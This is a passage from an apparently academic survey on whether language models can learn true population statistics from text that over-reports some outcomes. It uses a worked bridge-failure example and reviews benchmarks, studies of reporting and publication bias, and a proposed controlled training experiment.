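Models with equal loss can also differ in how they handle prompts that are rare in their training text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave it prompts such as "abaa", which never occur in that language because an a follows a b. The training loss does not depend on how a model completes these prompts, but the model completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, which had extra training to encourage or discourage this, reached the same test loss but matched the numbers at very different rates.

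Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version of this result for prompts that are possible but very unlikely. Two models can be arbitrarily close in their overall fit to the text even though only one can learn a task from examples in the prompt. A direct question about the failure rate of old bridges may be such a prompt, in which case a low loss is little evidence that the model will answer it correctly.

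### How one census table breaks the tie

The three worlds would no longer produce the same text if the corpus also included a ministry report giving the failure rate across all bridges. That rate would be 1.8% in the original world, 3.5% in the world with twice the failures, and 24.8% in the world without selection by outcome. With the 1.8% figure, the corpus determines that the failure rate among old bridges is 5%, provided that only the outcome affects which bridges get a document and that the ministry counted correctly.

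Training may still not lead a model to the 5%. If the model raises the probability it gives to the ministry's figure from 0.05 to 0.5, its loss falls by log 10, or 2.3, on one document. If it also started using the true rate in reports about individual old bridges, its loss would rise by 0.79 on each of the 185 documents, or 146 in total. The best predictor therefore keeps using 48.6% for reports about individual old bridges and 1.8% for ministry reports. It can treat the two as unrelated because no document in this corpus contains the number that comes from combining them.

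Combining news reports with a ministry total helps a text predictor only if it improves the prediction of some other text. Imagine that the corpus covers 200 countries, each with its own news reports and ministry total, and that engineering journals in many of them state the failure rate for old bridges. A model could memorise a figure that many documents repeat, but for a figure that appears only once, a model that had learned to divide the odds in the news by the reporting ratio would predict better than one that guessed. The more of these single-occurrence figures the corpus contains, the more training favours learning the calculation.

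These sentences may be scarce. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) lists exact quantities, simultaneous events and private perceptions among the things that text reliably under-represents. It concludes that models built from text will be better at relations and causes than at precise numbers.

A model might also apply to bridges a pattern it learned from other subjects. If the corpus has both news reports and full registers for fires and car crashes, the model could learn to expect that news generally overstates how often things go wrong, and adjust its answer about bridges to match. That would be a sensible guess, but the same bridge documents could have come from a country whose writers covered all bridges equally, and there the adjustment would make the answer worse.

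### Reading entailment off an ideal predictor

The most complete worked example of inferring unstated facts from text probabilities is about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "The old bridge collapsed" entails "A bridge collapsed". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that a perfect text predictor's probabilities can be used to work out which sentences entail which, if the people who wrote the text behaved as the paper's model assumes.

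In that model, a writer has beliefs w about the world and produces a text z with probability

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z))

Here I(z; w) is the information in the text, measured as the increase in the log-probability that a listener gives to w. The penalty c(z) could be the length of the text, and the positive number α sets the weight of information relative to that penalty. Merrill and colleagues call these speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as an effort to be informative without saying too much. They also assume that the listener takes in everything the text implies, so a sentence that follows logically from the earlier text adds no information.

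Under this model, x entails y exactly when

p(x then y) / p(x then stop) = p(y then y) / p(y then stop)

If x entails y, writing y after x adds no information, and neither does stopping after x. The ratio of the probabilities of these two choices therefore depends only on the effort of writing y. The same is true of repeating y or stopping after y, so the two ratios are equal.

The percentages in this example are invented. After "The old bridge collapsed", 20% of texts stop and 0.1% continue with "A bridge collapsed", so the ratio of continuing to stopping is 0.005. After "A bridge collapsed", 40% stop and 0.2% repeat the sentence. The ratio is the same, so the test indicates that "The old bridge collapsed" entails "A bridge collapsed". "Two people died" follows "The old bridge collapsed" in 4% of texts, a ratio of 0.2. If the ratio for repeating "Two people died" is 0.005, the test correctly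 indicates no entailment.

The proof needs exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues also estimated how many sentences would be enough to get them by counting. Their bound, with the settings they chose, works out at

n ≈ 1,280 × 21^(length + 1)

where the length is in words. This comes to about 10¹⁰ sentences for testing four-word sentences, which they put at roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3. For ten-word sentences it is about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, because longer strings are rarer.

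A trained model can estimate the probability of strings it has never seen, which might avoid the need for so much text. But the entailment test depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row, which is rare, and a model can get the probabilities of these repetitions badly wrong with almost no increase in its loss. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two did better than raw counts at separating entailed from non-entailed pairs in simulations with seven possible utterances and up to ten million texts by Gricean speakers. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that large models trained on natural text would estimate the probabilities of rare strings well enough.

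They also prove a more general result that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. A relation between meanings can be read from text probabilities if and only if any two systems of meaning that differ on the relation would give at least one text different probabilities. This condition has the same form as the definition of recoverability, with systems of meaning in place of worlds. Like that definition, it establishes whether an answer exists but gives no formula for it.

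The proof does not yield population statistics. It averages over writers' beliefs, weighted by how often people with those beliefs contribute to the corpus, and it barely restricts those weights. A corpus written mostly by people who had just seen a bridge collapse would give the same entailments as one written by inspectors.

### The same test on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, using sentence pairs that people had already labelled as entailed or not. Their score was the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand ratio. The theory predicts a score near zero for entailed pairs and a higher score for the others.

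On the broad collections, the score distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs tending to score higher. Models that predicted text better generally showed this reversed pattern more strongly. For sentences that depended on "and" or "or", though, the original direction worked better.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other sources for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After checking by hand, they found that such sentences made up between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (a news collection) of the total. By their reasoning, Gricean speakers would produce them less than 0.01% of the time. Of the examples they classified, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant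 reviewer described watery oysters at length, then added that they were disappointing.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried two changes to the speaker model. The first allows for listeners who miss things, which explains why people repeat themselves, but a version of the test that corrects for this still worked only in reverse. The second, more promising change assumes that an explanation makes the conclusion that follows it easier to take in, and so easier to state. That could make entailed sentences more likely than others, though it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The researchers also acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities, rather than human habits, might cause the reversal. They cite an erratum to the 2022 proof, according to which rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test.

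Without labelled pairs, someone who trusted the theory would have done worse than chance on most of these collections. The text probabilities did contain information about entailment, but using it required the right account of how people write. The labelled pairs exposed the mistake, just as a register of bridges exposes a wrong assumption about which bridges get written up.

### Whether text can be enough at all

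Bender and Koller (2020) reject the whole project in *Climbing towards NLU*, arguing that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages that two stranded people send each other well enough to imitate small talk. But when one of them describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot tell what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and when she asks for help against a bear, it cannot give any useful help.

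The argument depends on that definition of meaning and on training data that contains only form. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures. As evidence of what a model learns from form alone, they prompted GPT-2 with the bear emergency and got a useless reply. Later models handle such requests easily, but most of them have had training beyond text prediction, so their success does not settle the question of principle either.

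*The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 reply, makes a distinction that matters more for statistics. It holds that text is obviously enough for knowledge of structure but obviously not enough for acting in the world. A failure rate is a matter of structure. A model could give the correct odds ratio between age and failure without being able to pick out a bridge in a photograph, so the odds ratio could be learnable even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning. They mention the obstacle to learning the failure rate only in passing, which is that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Their example is that dogs have four legs, which writers have little reason to mention.

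Huh and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, proposing that models trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measure agreement between two models by comparing which items each model places close together. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, although the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. For example, models that learn which colours occur together in text arrange the colours much as models that learn this from images do, and both arrangements resemble human perception.

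Their mathematical argument applies to an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one observation in each medium, and each observation can always be traced back to its event. Things then occur together equally often in text, in images and in the world. For a family of models that learn from such co-occurrences, the similarity between two items approaches their pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence discussed earlier. All these models therefore end up with the same similarities, which match the pointwise mutual information in the world itself.

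The bridges violate the assumption because most of them have no document. This selection changes the pointwise mutual information of "old" and "failed", so models of this type would converge on the wrong value. Photographs would not necessarily help, because photographers also prefer collapsed bridges. If writers and photographers select events in the same way, models trained on their text and images can agree closely and share the same error.

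Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument holds strictly only when observations lose no information, and they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than remove them. In a small test, language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed, which suggests that omissions reduce agreement. The measure also doesn't capture frequencies, so two models could place "old bridge" next to exactly the same things and still differ on how often old bridges fail.

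A weaker version of the hypothesis fits selected text better. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis as a claim that models converge on whatever structure generates their observations. For text, that structure includes reporters and editors as well as bridges. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a language model approximates a "collective world model" that people have built through experience and put into language. On that view, a model's picture of bridges could be more accurate than one based on counting news reports, because some people who write about bridges are engineers who have inspected hundreds of sound ones. The model could also inherit any mistaken belief that most writers share.

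### What the corpus must contain for each statistic

The statistics discussed so far make very different demands on a corpus. In the table, a "report" is a document about a single bridge.

| Statistic | What the corpus must contain | What must be true of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (1.8% of bridges fail) | A rate or full count for all bridges; reports alone are enough only if coverage is unrelated to failure | Whoever counted did not select by outcome |
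| Risk in a group (5% of old bridges fail) | The group's own rate, or the overall rate plus reports on failed and sound bridges of each age | If the overall rate is used, only the outcome affects coverage |
| Odds ratio (5.21, old to new) | Reports on failed and sound bridges of each age | The effects of age and outcome on the reporting rate multiply |
| Ranking (old bridges are riskier) | The same reports | The reporting ratio for new bridges is less than 5.21 times that for old ones |
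| Reverse conditional (55.6% of failed bridges are old) | Reports on failed bridges of each age | Age does not affect which failures get covered |
| Causal effect (how age changes the failure rate) | The risk by age at each level of the causes that age and failure share, and the share of all bridges at each level | The conditions for risk hold at each level, and documents record every shared cause |

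A good predictor already has the probabilities needed for the odds ratio, the ranking and the reverse conditional, because training fits them. To estimate prevalence, risk or causal effects, a model usually has to find a second kind of document. For risk and causal effects, it usually also has to combine that document with the reports, a step that training may not reward.

Text can also provide evidence for the conditions in the last column. Web text includes inspection rules that specify which bridges get a report, journalists' accounts of how they choose stories, and studies that compare coverage with official counts, such as the one by Our World in Data. With enough of this material, a model could infer the reporting ratio for a subject that has no register. The model can use these documents as the analyst uses the diagram, though they may be wrong or may describe a different newspaper.

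### What a continuation estimates

Suppose a model fits its corpus perfectly and someone gives it the beginning of a sentence. The probability it assigns to a continuation is then

P(continuation | prompt, S = 1)

A text predictor could learn how often people who wrote the prompt went on to write the continuation. This frequency describes what someone would have written, given that someone wrote anything. For a sentence about an old bridge, the correct frequency is 48.6%, or 85% if the corpus has the repeated coverage described earlier.

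Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, separate three distributions that researchers often treat as one:

- The **completion distribution** describes how texts continue.
- The **response distribution** describes how a system should answer when it tries to give the best answer.
- The **event distribution** describes how often things happen.

A text predictor's completions match how often events happen only if its training text consists of faithful reports that cover events in proportion to their frequency. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

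Tuning a model to answer questions moves it towards the response distribution but does not correct the selection bias in the corpus. If the model is asked whether a particular old bridge failed, and is scored on accuracy, its best policy is always to say no, whether 5%, 9.5% or 48.6% of old bridges fail. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the failure rate from a probability close to 1 on "no".

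Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability, so that the most accurate answer matches the event distribution. This can work only if the model represents the statistic. Without further tuning, the model also continues a request for a percentage like any other prompt, so its answer reflects the percentages that people publish, which may be the alarming ones. Wagner and Abend add that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, but they think better models can overcome this. Removing a bias from token probabilities would require changing the training text or the loss.

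Different wordings can also call up different reporting processes. Suppose the corpus contains the reports on 185 old bridges and also a register with one line for each of the 2,000 old bridges in the country:

| Beginning of the text | Share continuing with a failure |
|---|---|
| Resembles a news report | 90/185 = 48.6% |
| Resembles a line in the register | 100/2,000 = 5.0% |
| Could be either | 190/2,185 = 8.7% |

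One model fitted to one corpus gives all three numbers. The third depends on how many documents of each kind the corpus builder happened to include. A prompt that looks like a register entry gets the right answer here, but only because the corpus contains a register and the prompt resembles its entries closely enough.

One failed prompt is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a statistic. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a prompt as an experimental design, which includes the instruction, the order and format of the evidence, and the phrases allowed as answers. The allowed phrases matter because a model may divide its probability among "failed", "collapsed" and "gave way", so checking only one of them would underestimate the total probability of that outcome.

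An analyst can still use continuations as estimates of the selected distribution. Two prompts written like news reports, one about an old bridge and one about a new one, give the failure rates in the corpus. The analyst can compute the odds ratio from these rates, or correct them with a known reporting ratio, just as with counts. If the corpus has six documents for each failed bridge and one for each sound one, the analyst must divide the odds by 108 instead of 18, because the model learned from documents and each failed bridge therefore counts six times.

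## Checking a language model against population statistics

One way to check whether a model gives the right frequencies is to ask it about a population that has already been properly surveyed. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* with ten datasets about the United States, and the models did badly. It is harder to say why. The corpus may not determine the statistics, training may not have extracted them, or the questions may not have brought them out.

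### The benchmark

Seven of the datasets are national surveys of income and employment, health, drug use, household finances and political attitudes. The other three are official figures on university degrees, occupations and arrests. Each task is to estimate one conditional distribution, such as marijuana use by age. Of the 169 tasks, 75 define groups by a single attribute. The other 94 concern yes/no outcomes and define groups by two to five attributes at once, such as diabetes by age, sex, race and income. For these 94, the researchers took the true values from a prediction model they fitted to the survey records.

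Plečko and colleagues asked each question in two ways. The first was about an individual, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. They labelled the possible answers with letters and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. If "yes" gets 0.01 and "no" gets 0.03, the model's figure for marijuana use is 25%. They repeated this with the answers in different orders, because an answer's position in the list can affect its probability. The second way asked for the probability itself and offered 22 options: 0%, twenty ranges of five percentage points each, and 100%. They took the midpoint of the chosen range as the model's answer.

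The distance between a model's answers P̃ and the survey's P adds up the errors in each group and weights the groups by size:

D = Σ_x P(x) Σ_y |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. Yes/no outcomes also have a second baseline, which predicts 0% for every group if the outcome applies to a minority of people and 100% if it applies to a majority. For these outcomes, a score of 0 corresponds to whichever baseline is closer to the truth. A score of 100 means that the model's answers differ from the survey by no more than would be expected from sampling error.

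| Best average score among open-weight models | Asked about an individual | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by one attribute (75 tasks) | 22 | 41 |
| Groups defined by two to five attributes (94 tasks) | 17 | 33 |

Plečko and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the 94 harder tasks. Both beat the open-weight models. But a third baseline, which gives every group the overall average for the outcome, scored 46 on those 63 tasks. According to the paper, every model would have scored close to 0 if this baseline had been used as the zero point. The models' answers about particular groups were therefore little better, if at all, than using one national figure for each outcome.

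### What a low score can mean

The scoring heavily penalizes the kind of error that selection by outcome produces. A model that learned the bridge documents perfectly would give failure rates of 48.6% for old bridges and 15.4% for new ones. Its odds ratio of 5.21 would be correct, but it would score 0 because its average error would be 20 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for answering 0% for every bridge. Answering 1.8% for every bridge, which ignores age, would score 29. If random guessing alone set the zero point, the model that learned the documents would score 58.

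A low score could therefore mean that a model has the associations wrong or that it has only the overall level wrong. To help tell which, an analyst could take a model's existing answers to each yes/no task, divide all the odds by one number chosen to make the overall rate correct, and score the answers again. For the bridges, that number is 18, and the score would rise from 0 to 100. A large improvement on the real tasks would mean that the models had the differences between groups roughly right but the overall level wrong, as selection by outcome predicts. A general tendency to overstate probabilities would produce the same improvement, so the check could rule out selection more easily than confirm it.

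The form of the question accounts for some of the low scores. Asking for a probability instead of an individual's answer nearly doubled the best averages, which fits Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for the probability directly. Even the probability format can produce low scores for rare outcomes. A model with perfect knowledge of the bridges could choose "0%–5%" for both age groups, and the midpoint of 2.5% would score 6.

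Other work on elicitation gives mixed evidence about how much format matters. *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024) asked models such as GPT-4 Turbo for the percentile of a number in a given mathematical distribution. A single worked example from the same distribution cut the average error by 59%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one number with asking for five weighted estimates, without tools or web search, in models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one effect reached the minimum size that Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. Jhang's tests used judgement problems rather than population statistics, but they suggest that small changes of format will not correct a model whose estimates are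 far off.

Later tuning seems to explain little. The tuned versions of the open-weight models scored at least as well as the untuned ones on the harder tasks. Most models also scored only slightly lower on the 118 of 169 tasks that involve sex or race, where training against stereotypes might have distorted their answers.

#### Why some datasets went better

Models did best on arrests, degrees, occupations and the census survey. For the first three, the agencies' websites have the exact tables the questions were based on. The obvious explanation is that the corpus contained the answers in summary tables.

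Plečko and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing each task's score with the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A memorised answer should be both confident and correct. They found no such pattern in the two models they examined, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4. But this is a test for memorised questions and answers, and a model could have learned the statistics from an agency's table, or from articles that quote it, without seeing the benchmark's wording. The test also doesn't show whether the statistics could be recovered from the rest of the corpus.

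The same three datasets also differ from the others in that the model has to estimate the sex or race of people in a given category, such as the share of men among people arrested for burglary. If the type of crime affects coverage but the sex of the person arrested does not, ordinary crime reports contain the right shares, because each share is calculated within one type of crime. In the drug-use tasks, the model has to estimate the outcome given the group, such as the share of a group that has used cocaine. Whether someone has used cocaine probably affects whether anyone writes about it, so individual stories are a much worse guide. A model might therefore estimate the shares in the three datasets with tables online correctly without having seen the tables.

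Reversing the question could help distinguish these explanations. The arrest table gives both the share of burglary arrests that are of men and the share of men's arrests that are for burglary. A model that learned from the table should estimate both about equally well, while one that learned from news reports should estimate the first well but overestimate the second for crimes that newspapers cover heavily.

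#### Letting the model look things up

In the main results, models answered without searching the web. Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, all about health insurance, smoking or marijuana use in groups defined by two or three attributes, such as education and sex. It again scored 0 on all 11.

This is weak evidence that the information was unavailable. The true values for these tasks were calculated from individual survey records, so the breakdown the model needed may not have been on any web page. A system that could download the records and run code might well succeed, but that would test its ability to analyse a survey rather than what it had learned from text.

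### Larger and newer models

Before the benchmark existed, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether pretrained models correct for what people leave out, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* They looked at actions, outcomes and properties. The models partly corrected for the omissions, giving better estimates for events that are frequent but seldom mentioned. But they also overestimated very rare events, by more than the corpus overrepresents them.

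Two years later, *Are ever larger octopi still influenced by reporting biases?* (Liu and Collier, 2022) tested models on the usual colours of objects. Large models of the time, including GPT-3 and PaLM, did much better than small ones. Their answers were closer to human judgement than to counts of word combinations in sources such as Google Books. Liu and Collier took this as evidence that larger models can overcome reporting bias.

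The result is encouraging about omission but is weaker evidence about selection. The large models were trained on much besides books, so their output could depart from the counts in Google Books without departing from those in their own training text. People also sometimes state an object's typical colour outright, for instance in children's books and encyclopedias, and one such statement can correct for many sentences that leave the colour out.

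*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on statistics they are unlikely to have read, created by combining conditions at random. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The test used 178 such statistics, built from data on health, salaries and company funding, and the models had no access to search. Overall, a model's estimate was about as good as one from five randomly chosen members of the group. On the health questions, o4-mini's estimate beat a five-person sample 74% of the time, but beat a 30-person sample only 38% of the time. On salaries, it lost to a five-job sample more often than it won. Models therefore have some ability to estimate unpublished figures, at least in health, though a tiny survey can match it.

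Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, but studies from 2026 cover newer models on different tasks. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result of a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. Imam queried the models through an API and reports no use of web search. In 382 cases, the group differed from its country by too much to be sampling noise. The Claude models correctly said whether the group was above or below the national figure in 79% to 83% of these cases, counting an answer equal to the national figure as half right. A simple statistical model of demographic differences was right in 77%.

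On a set of 2,145 more recent group results, the Claude models' error was about a quarter lower than the error from using the national figure for every group. Models that are given the overall level can evidently add some information about the groups, which the models in the 2025 benchmark hardly did without it. But most of the recent questions repeated earlier surveys, so the models may have read about similar results. Imam founded the company that sells a competing model, which scored about as well as Claude on direction, so Imam has no obvious reason to overstate how well Claude did.

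Models did much worse on a harder test. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer four questions from the World Values Survey as people with a given country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several recent open-weight ones, some with extra training on German or Mexican answers. The researchers measured accuracy, on a scale up to 1, by how close a model's answers for each group were to the survey's. They also compared every pair of groups to see whether pairs that differ strongly in the survey also differ strongly in the model. Median accuracy was 0.83, but the median correlation for the pairs was only about 0.06. Nearly half of the 164 sets of answers came straight from next-token probabilities, so the models could not have looked those answers up.

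These two results are compatible because Imam supplied the national figure and asked about groups defined by one or two attributes, while da Silva and colleagues had the model play a person described by half a dozen attributes. *Necessary for What?* (2026) also finds that simulated respondents make groups look more alike than they are. The simulations mostly preserve differences in people's circumstances but shrink or even reverse differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups.

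Selection by outcome alone preserves the ranking of groups, so it would not produce those reversals. Either people write about different groups' attitudes in very different ways, or something went wrong in learning or elicitation.

### Do models inherit publication bias?

Scientific literature is a good place to look for inherited selection because researchers have measured how strongly published papers favour positive results. Only a few groups have tested models for this inherited selection, and some of the most informative tests have been proposed but not yet run.

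*When More Evidence Hurts* (Sun and Guo, 2026) used 140 questions about treatments from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. In 70 cases the treatment worked, and in 70 it had no effect. A language model without access to the literature got 91.4% of the questions right when the treatment worked, but only 42.9% when it had no effect.

These percentages correspond to 64 and 30 correct answers. If every mistake was a choice of the opposite label, the model called 104 of the 140 treatments beneficial when only 70 were. The odds that it called a treatment beneficial were still 8 times as high for treatments that worked as for those that did not. The model therefore distinguished the two kinds fairly well but called too many treatments beneficial, which is the pattern that selection by outcome leaves in a corpus. A tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests would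 produce the same pattern, so the test cannot establish that publication bias was the cause.

Lookup made things worse. When the system retrieved published papers before answering, its accuracy on treatments with no effect fell to 31.4%. Sun and Guo offer a simple model of why. Suppose that each paper reports a benefit with probability ½ + b, even if the treatment does nothing, and that the system goes with the majority. After t papers, the probability of wrongly concluding that the treatment works is approximately

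Φ(b√t / σ), where σ² = (½ + b)(½ − b)

and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In their simulation with b = 0.1, this error rose from 61% to 81% as the number of papers grew to 20.

Their own system, which builds a graph of claims from paper abstracts, got 40% of the no-effect cases right when it always searched for 20 steps and 61.4% right when it had rules for stopping early. Stopping early reduces these errors but doesn't supply the missing null results. The Cochrane labels may also have some publication bias, since the reviews draw on the same literature.

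In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used four language models to simulate the participants in 14 published psychology experiments. Later replications with people had confirmed nine of the findings and failed to confirm five. If the models had only learned the published claims, the simulations should have reproduced all 14 findings. In most settings, they reproduced few or none of the five that had failed to replicate.

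This is weak evidence against the simplest form of inheritance, because the models also missed many of the real effects, and a model that rarely produces any effect will rarely produce a false one. Mistral 7B at its least random setting, for example, reproduced only 22% of the findings that people had confirmed. Some models gave the same answer nearly every time, which made it impossible to calculate an effect, and Saynova and colleagues counted those cases as failed replications. The replication results had also been public since 2018, so the models' training data may have included them.

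*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes testing language models on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what was known when it started. Lee expects them to be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

One of Lee's main measures, the area under the ROC curve, would not detect the bias. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful trial a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so it depends only on how the trials are ranked. Multiplying all the estimated odds of success by 18 would leave it unchanged, so a model could have a perfect score and still be far too optimistic. Comparing the average estimate with the actual success rate would show the bias. The trials should also end after the model's training cutoff, or its estimates may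 reflect results that were in the training data.

Lee also proposes adding records of past trials to the prompt, with successes only, failures only, or both. Another proposal is to compare medical fields, using registries to measure how far the published success rate in each field exceeds the real one. If models made larger errors in fields with more publication bias, general optimism would be a poor explanation, since it should affect all fields alike. Of the tests on real literature, this one comes closest to identifying the cause.

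Chauhan describes the case of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. Early psychology papers support the idea, but a large multi-lab study found little evidence for it. A researcher could easily turn this case into a test by asking a system for ways to improve self-control, with and without the replication study among its sources, and checking whether its answers rely on the idea.

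### A test that separates the explanations

An experimenter who writes the training text can control which events enter it, which isn't possible with an existing model. Plečko and colleagues have already run one part of such an experiment. They sampled 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and 2,500 from a health survey, had a language model write a short story about each person, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. Because every sampled person got a story and each story had to include every recorded fact, selecting people or omitting facts should not have distorted the stories.

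The training helped little. On the drug-use tasks with one attribute, when the question asked for a probability, Llama improved on 6 of 10 tasks and Mistral on 3. Neither improved on any of the 33 tasks with more attributes. Selection within the stories cannot be the reason. But with 2,500 people, each detailed group is small, and the tests used questions rather than the openings of similar stories. The models may have learned the frequencies as a fact about stories without connecting them to the questions.

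A fuller experiment could use invented countries, so that the model has no other source of information about them. Each would have its own bridges, failure rates and reporting ratio k. The experimenter would write one short report per covered bridge and train copies of the same model on different versions of the corpus:

- **Even coverage:** writers cover failed and sound bridges at the same rate.
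- **Selected reports:** writers cover failed bridges more often, at known rates.
- **Selected reports with totals:** the corpus also has a ministry table with the overall failure rate in each country.
- **Selected reports with totals and some answers:** for half of the countries, the corpus also states the failure rate among old bridges.

All versions should have the same number of bridge reports. The experiment needs many countries because, when the true odds ratio is 5.21, chance alone could put the ratio in 653 reports between about 3.6 and 7.6. The value of k should also vary unpredictably between countries. If it were 18 everywhere, a model that had seen some totals could learn to divide by 18 and apply that rule to countries without a total.

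The experimenter would then obtain each statistic in two ways. One is to give the model the opening words of a report and read off the probabilities of "failed" and "stands". The other is to ask directly for a percentage. Finally, the experimenter could tune the model to answer direct questions about some countries and test it on the rest. For a country with the familiar numbers, the explanations predict different results:

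| If the main problem is | Even coverage | Selected reports | Selected reports with totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus does not fix the statistic | All statistics are right | Ranking and odds ratio (5.21) are right, but overall failure rate comes out near 24.8% | Overall rate is right (1.8%), and the model can reach 5% for old bridges |
| Training does not extract it | Odds ratio and rates are wrong, however one asks | Odds ratio is wrong too | Model may repeat the 1.8% but does not get 5% for old bridges |
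| The question does not bring it out | Continuations are right and direct answers wrong, until tuning or rewording fixes them | Continuations give 5.21, but direct answers do not | Rewording or tuning on other countries brings out the 5% |

More than one problem may be present, so it helps to check which change corrects which error. If adding totals corrects the rates and the odds ratio was already right, selection caused the error. If the odds ratio improves only with more training on the same reports, the model had not yet learned what the corpus contained. The version with some answers tests for an intermediate case, in which the corpus determines the 5% but ordinary training does not reward the model for inferring it.

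Two kinds of country would serve as controls. The first is a pair with identical reports but different failure rates, like the worlds compared earlier. Without totals, no model should be able to distinguish the two countries. If one can, the experiment must be leaking information about which is which.

The second control is a country where writers are more likely to write about a sound old bridge than a sound new one. In the earlier example, this preference lowered the odds ratio in the reports to 1.04. A model that relies on the reports should give roughly that figure. If it gives a figure near 5, it is using an assumption about old bridges that did not come from the reports, and its correct answers for other countries deserve less credit.

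A small model trained on simple reports might fail where a larger one would succeed, so the experiment would need several model sizes. A weaker version is possible for a finished model, whose training corpus can't be changed. One can ask the model for the failure rate among old bridges, then ask again with the overall rate in the prompt, as Imam did with national survey results. If the answer moves from 48.6% to about 5%, the model had learned that old bridges fail more often but not how often bridges fail overall. If the answer moves to 1.8%, the model has only repeated the overall rate from the prompt.
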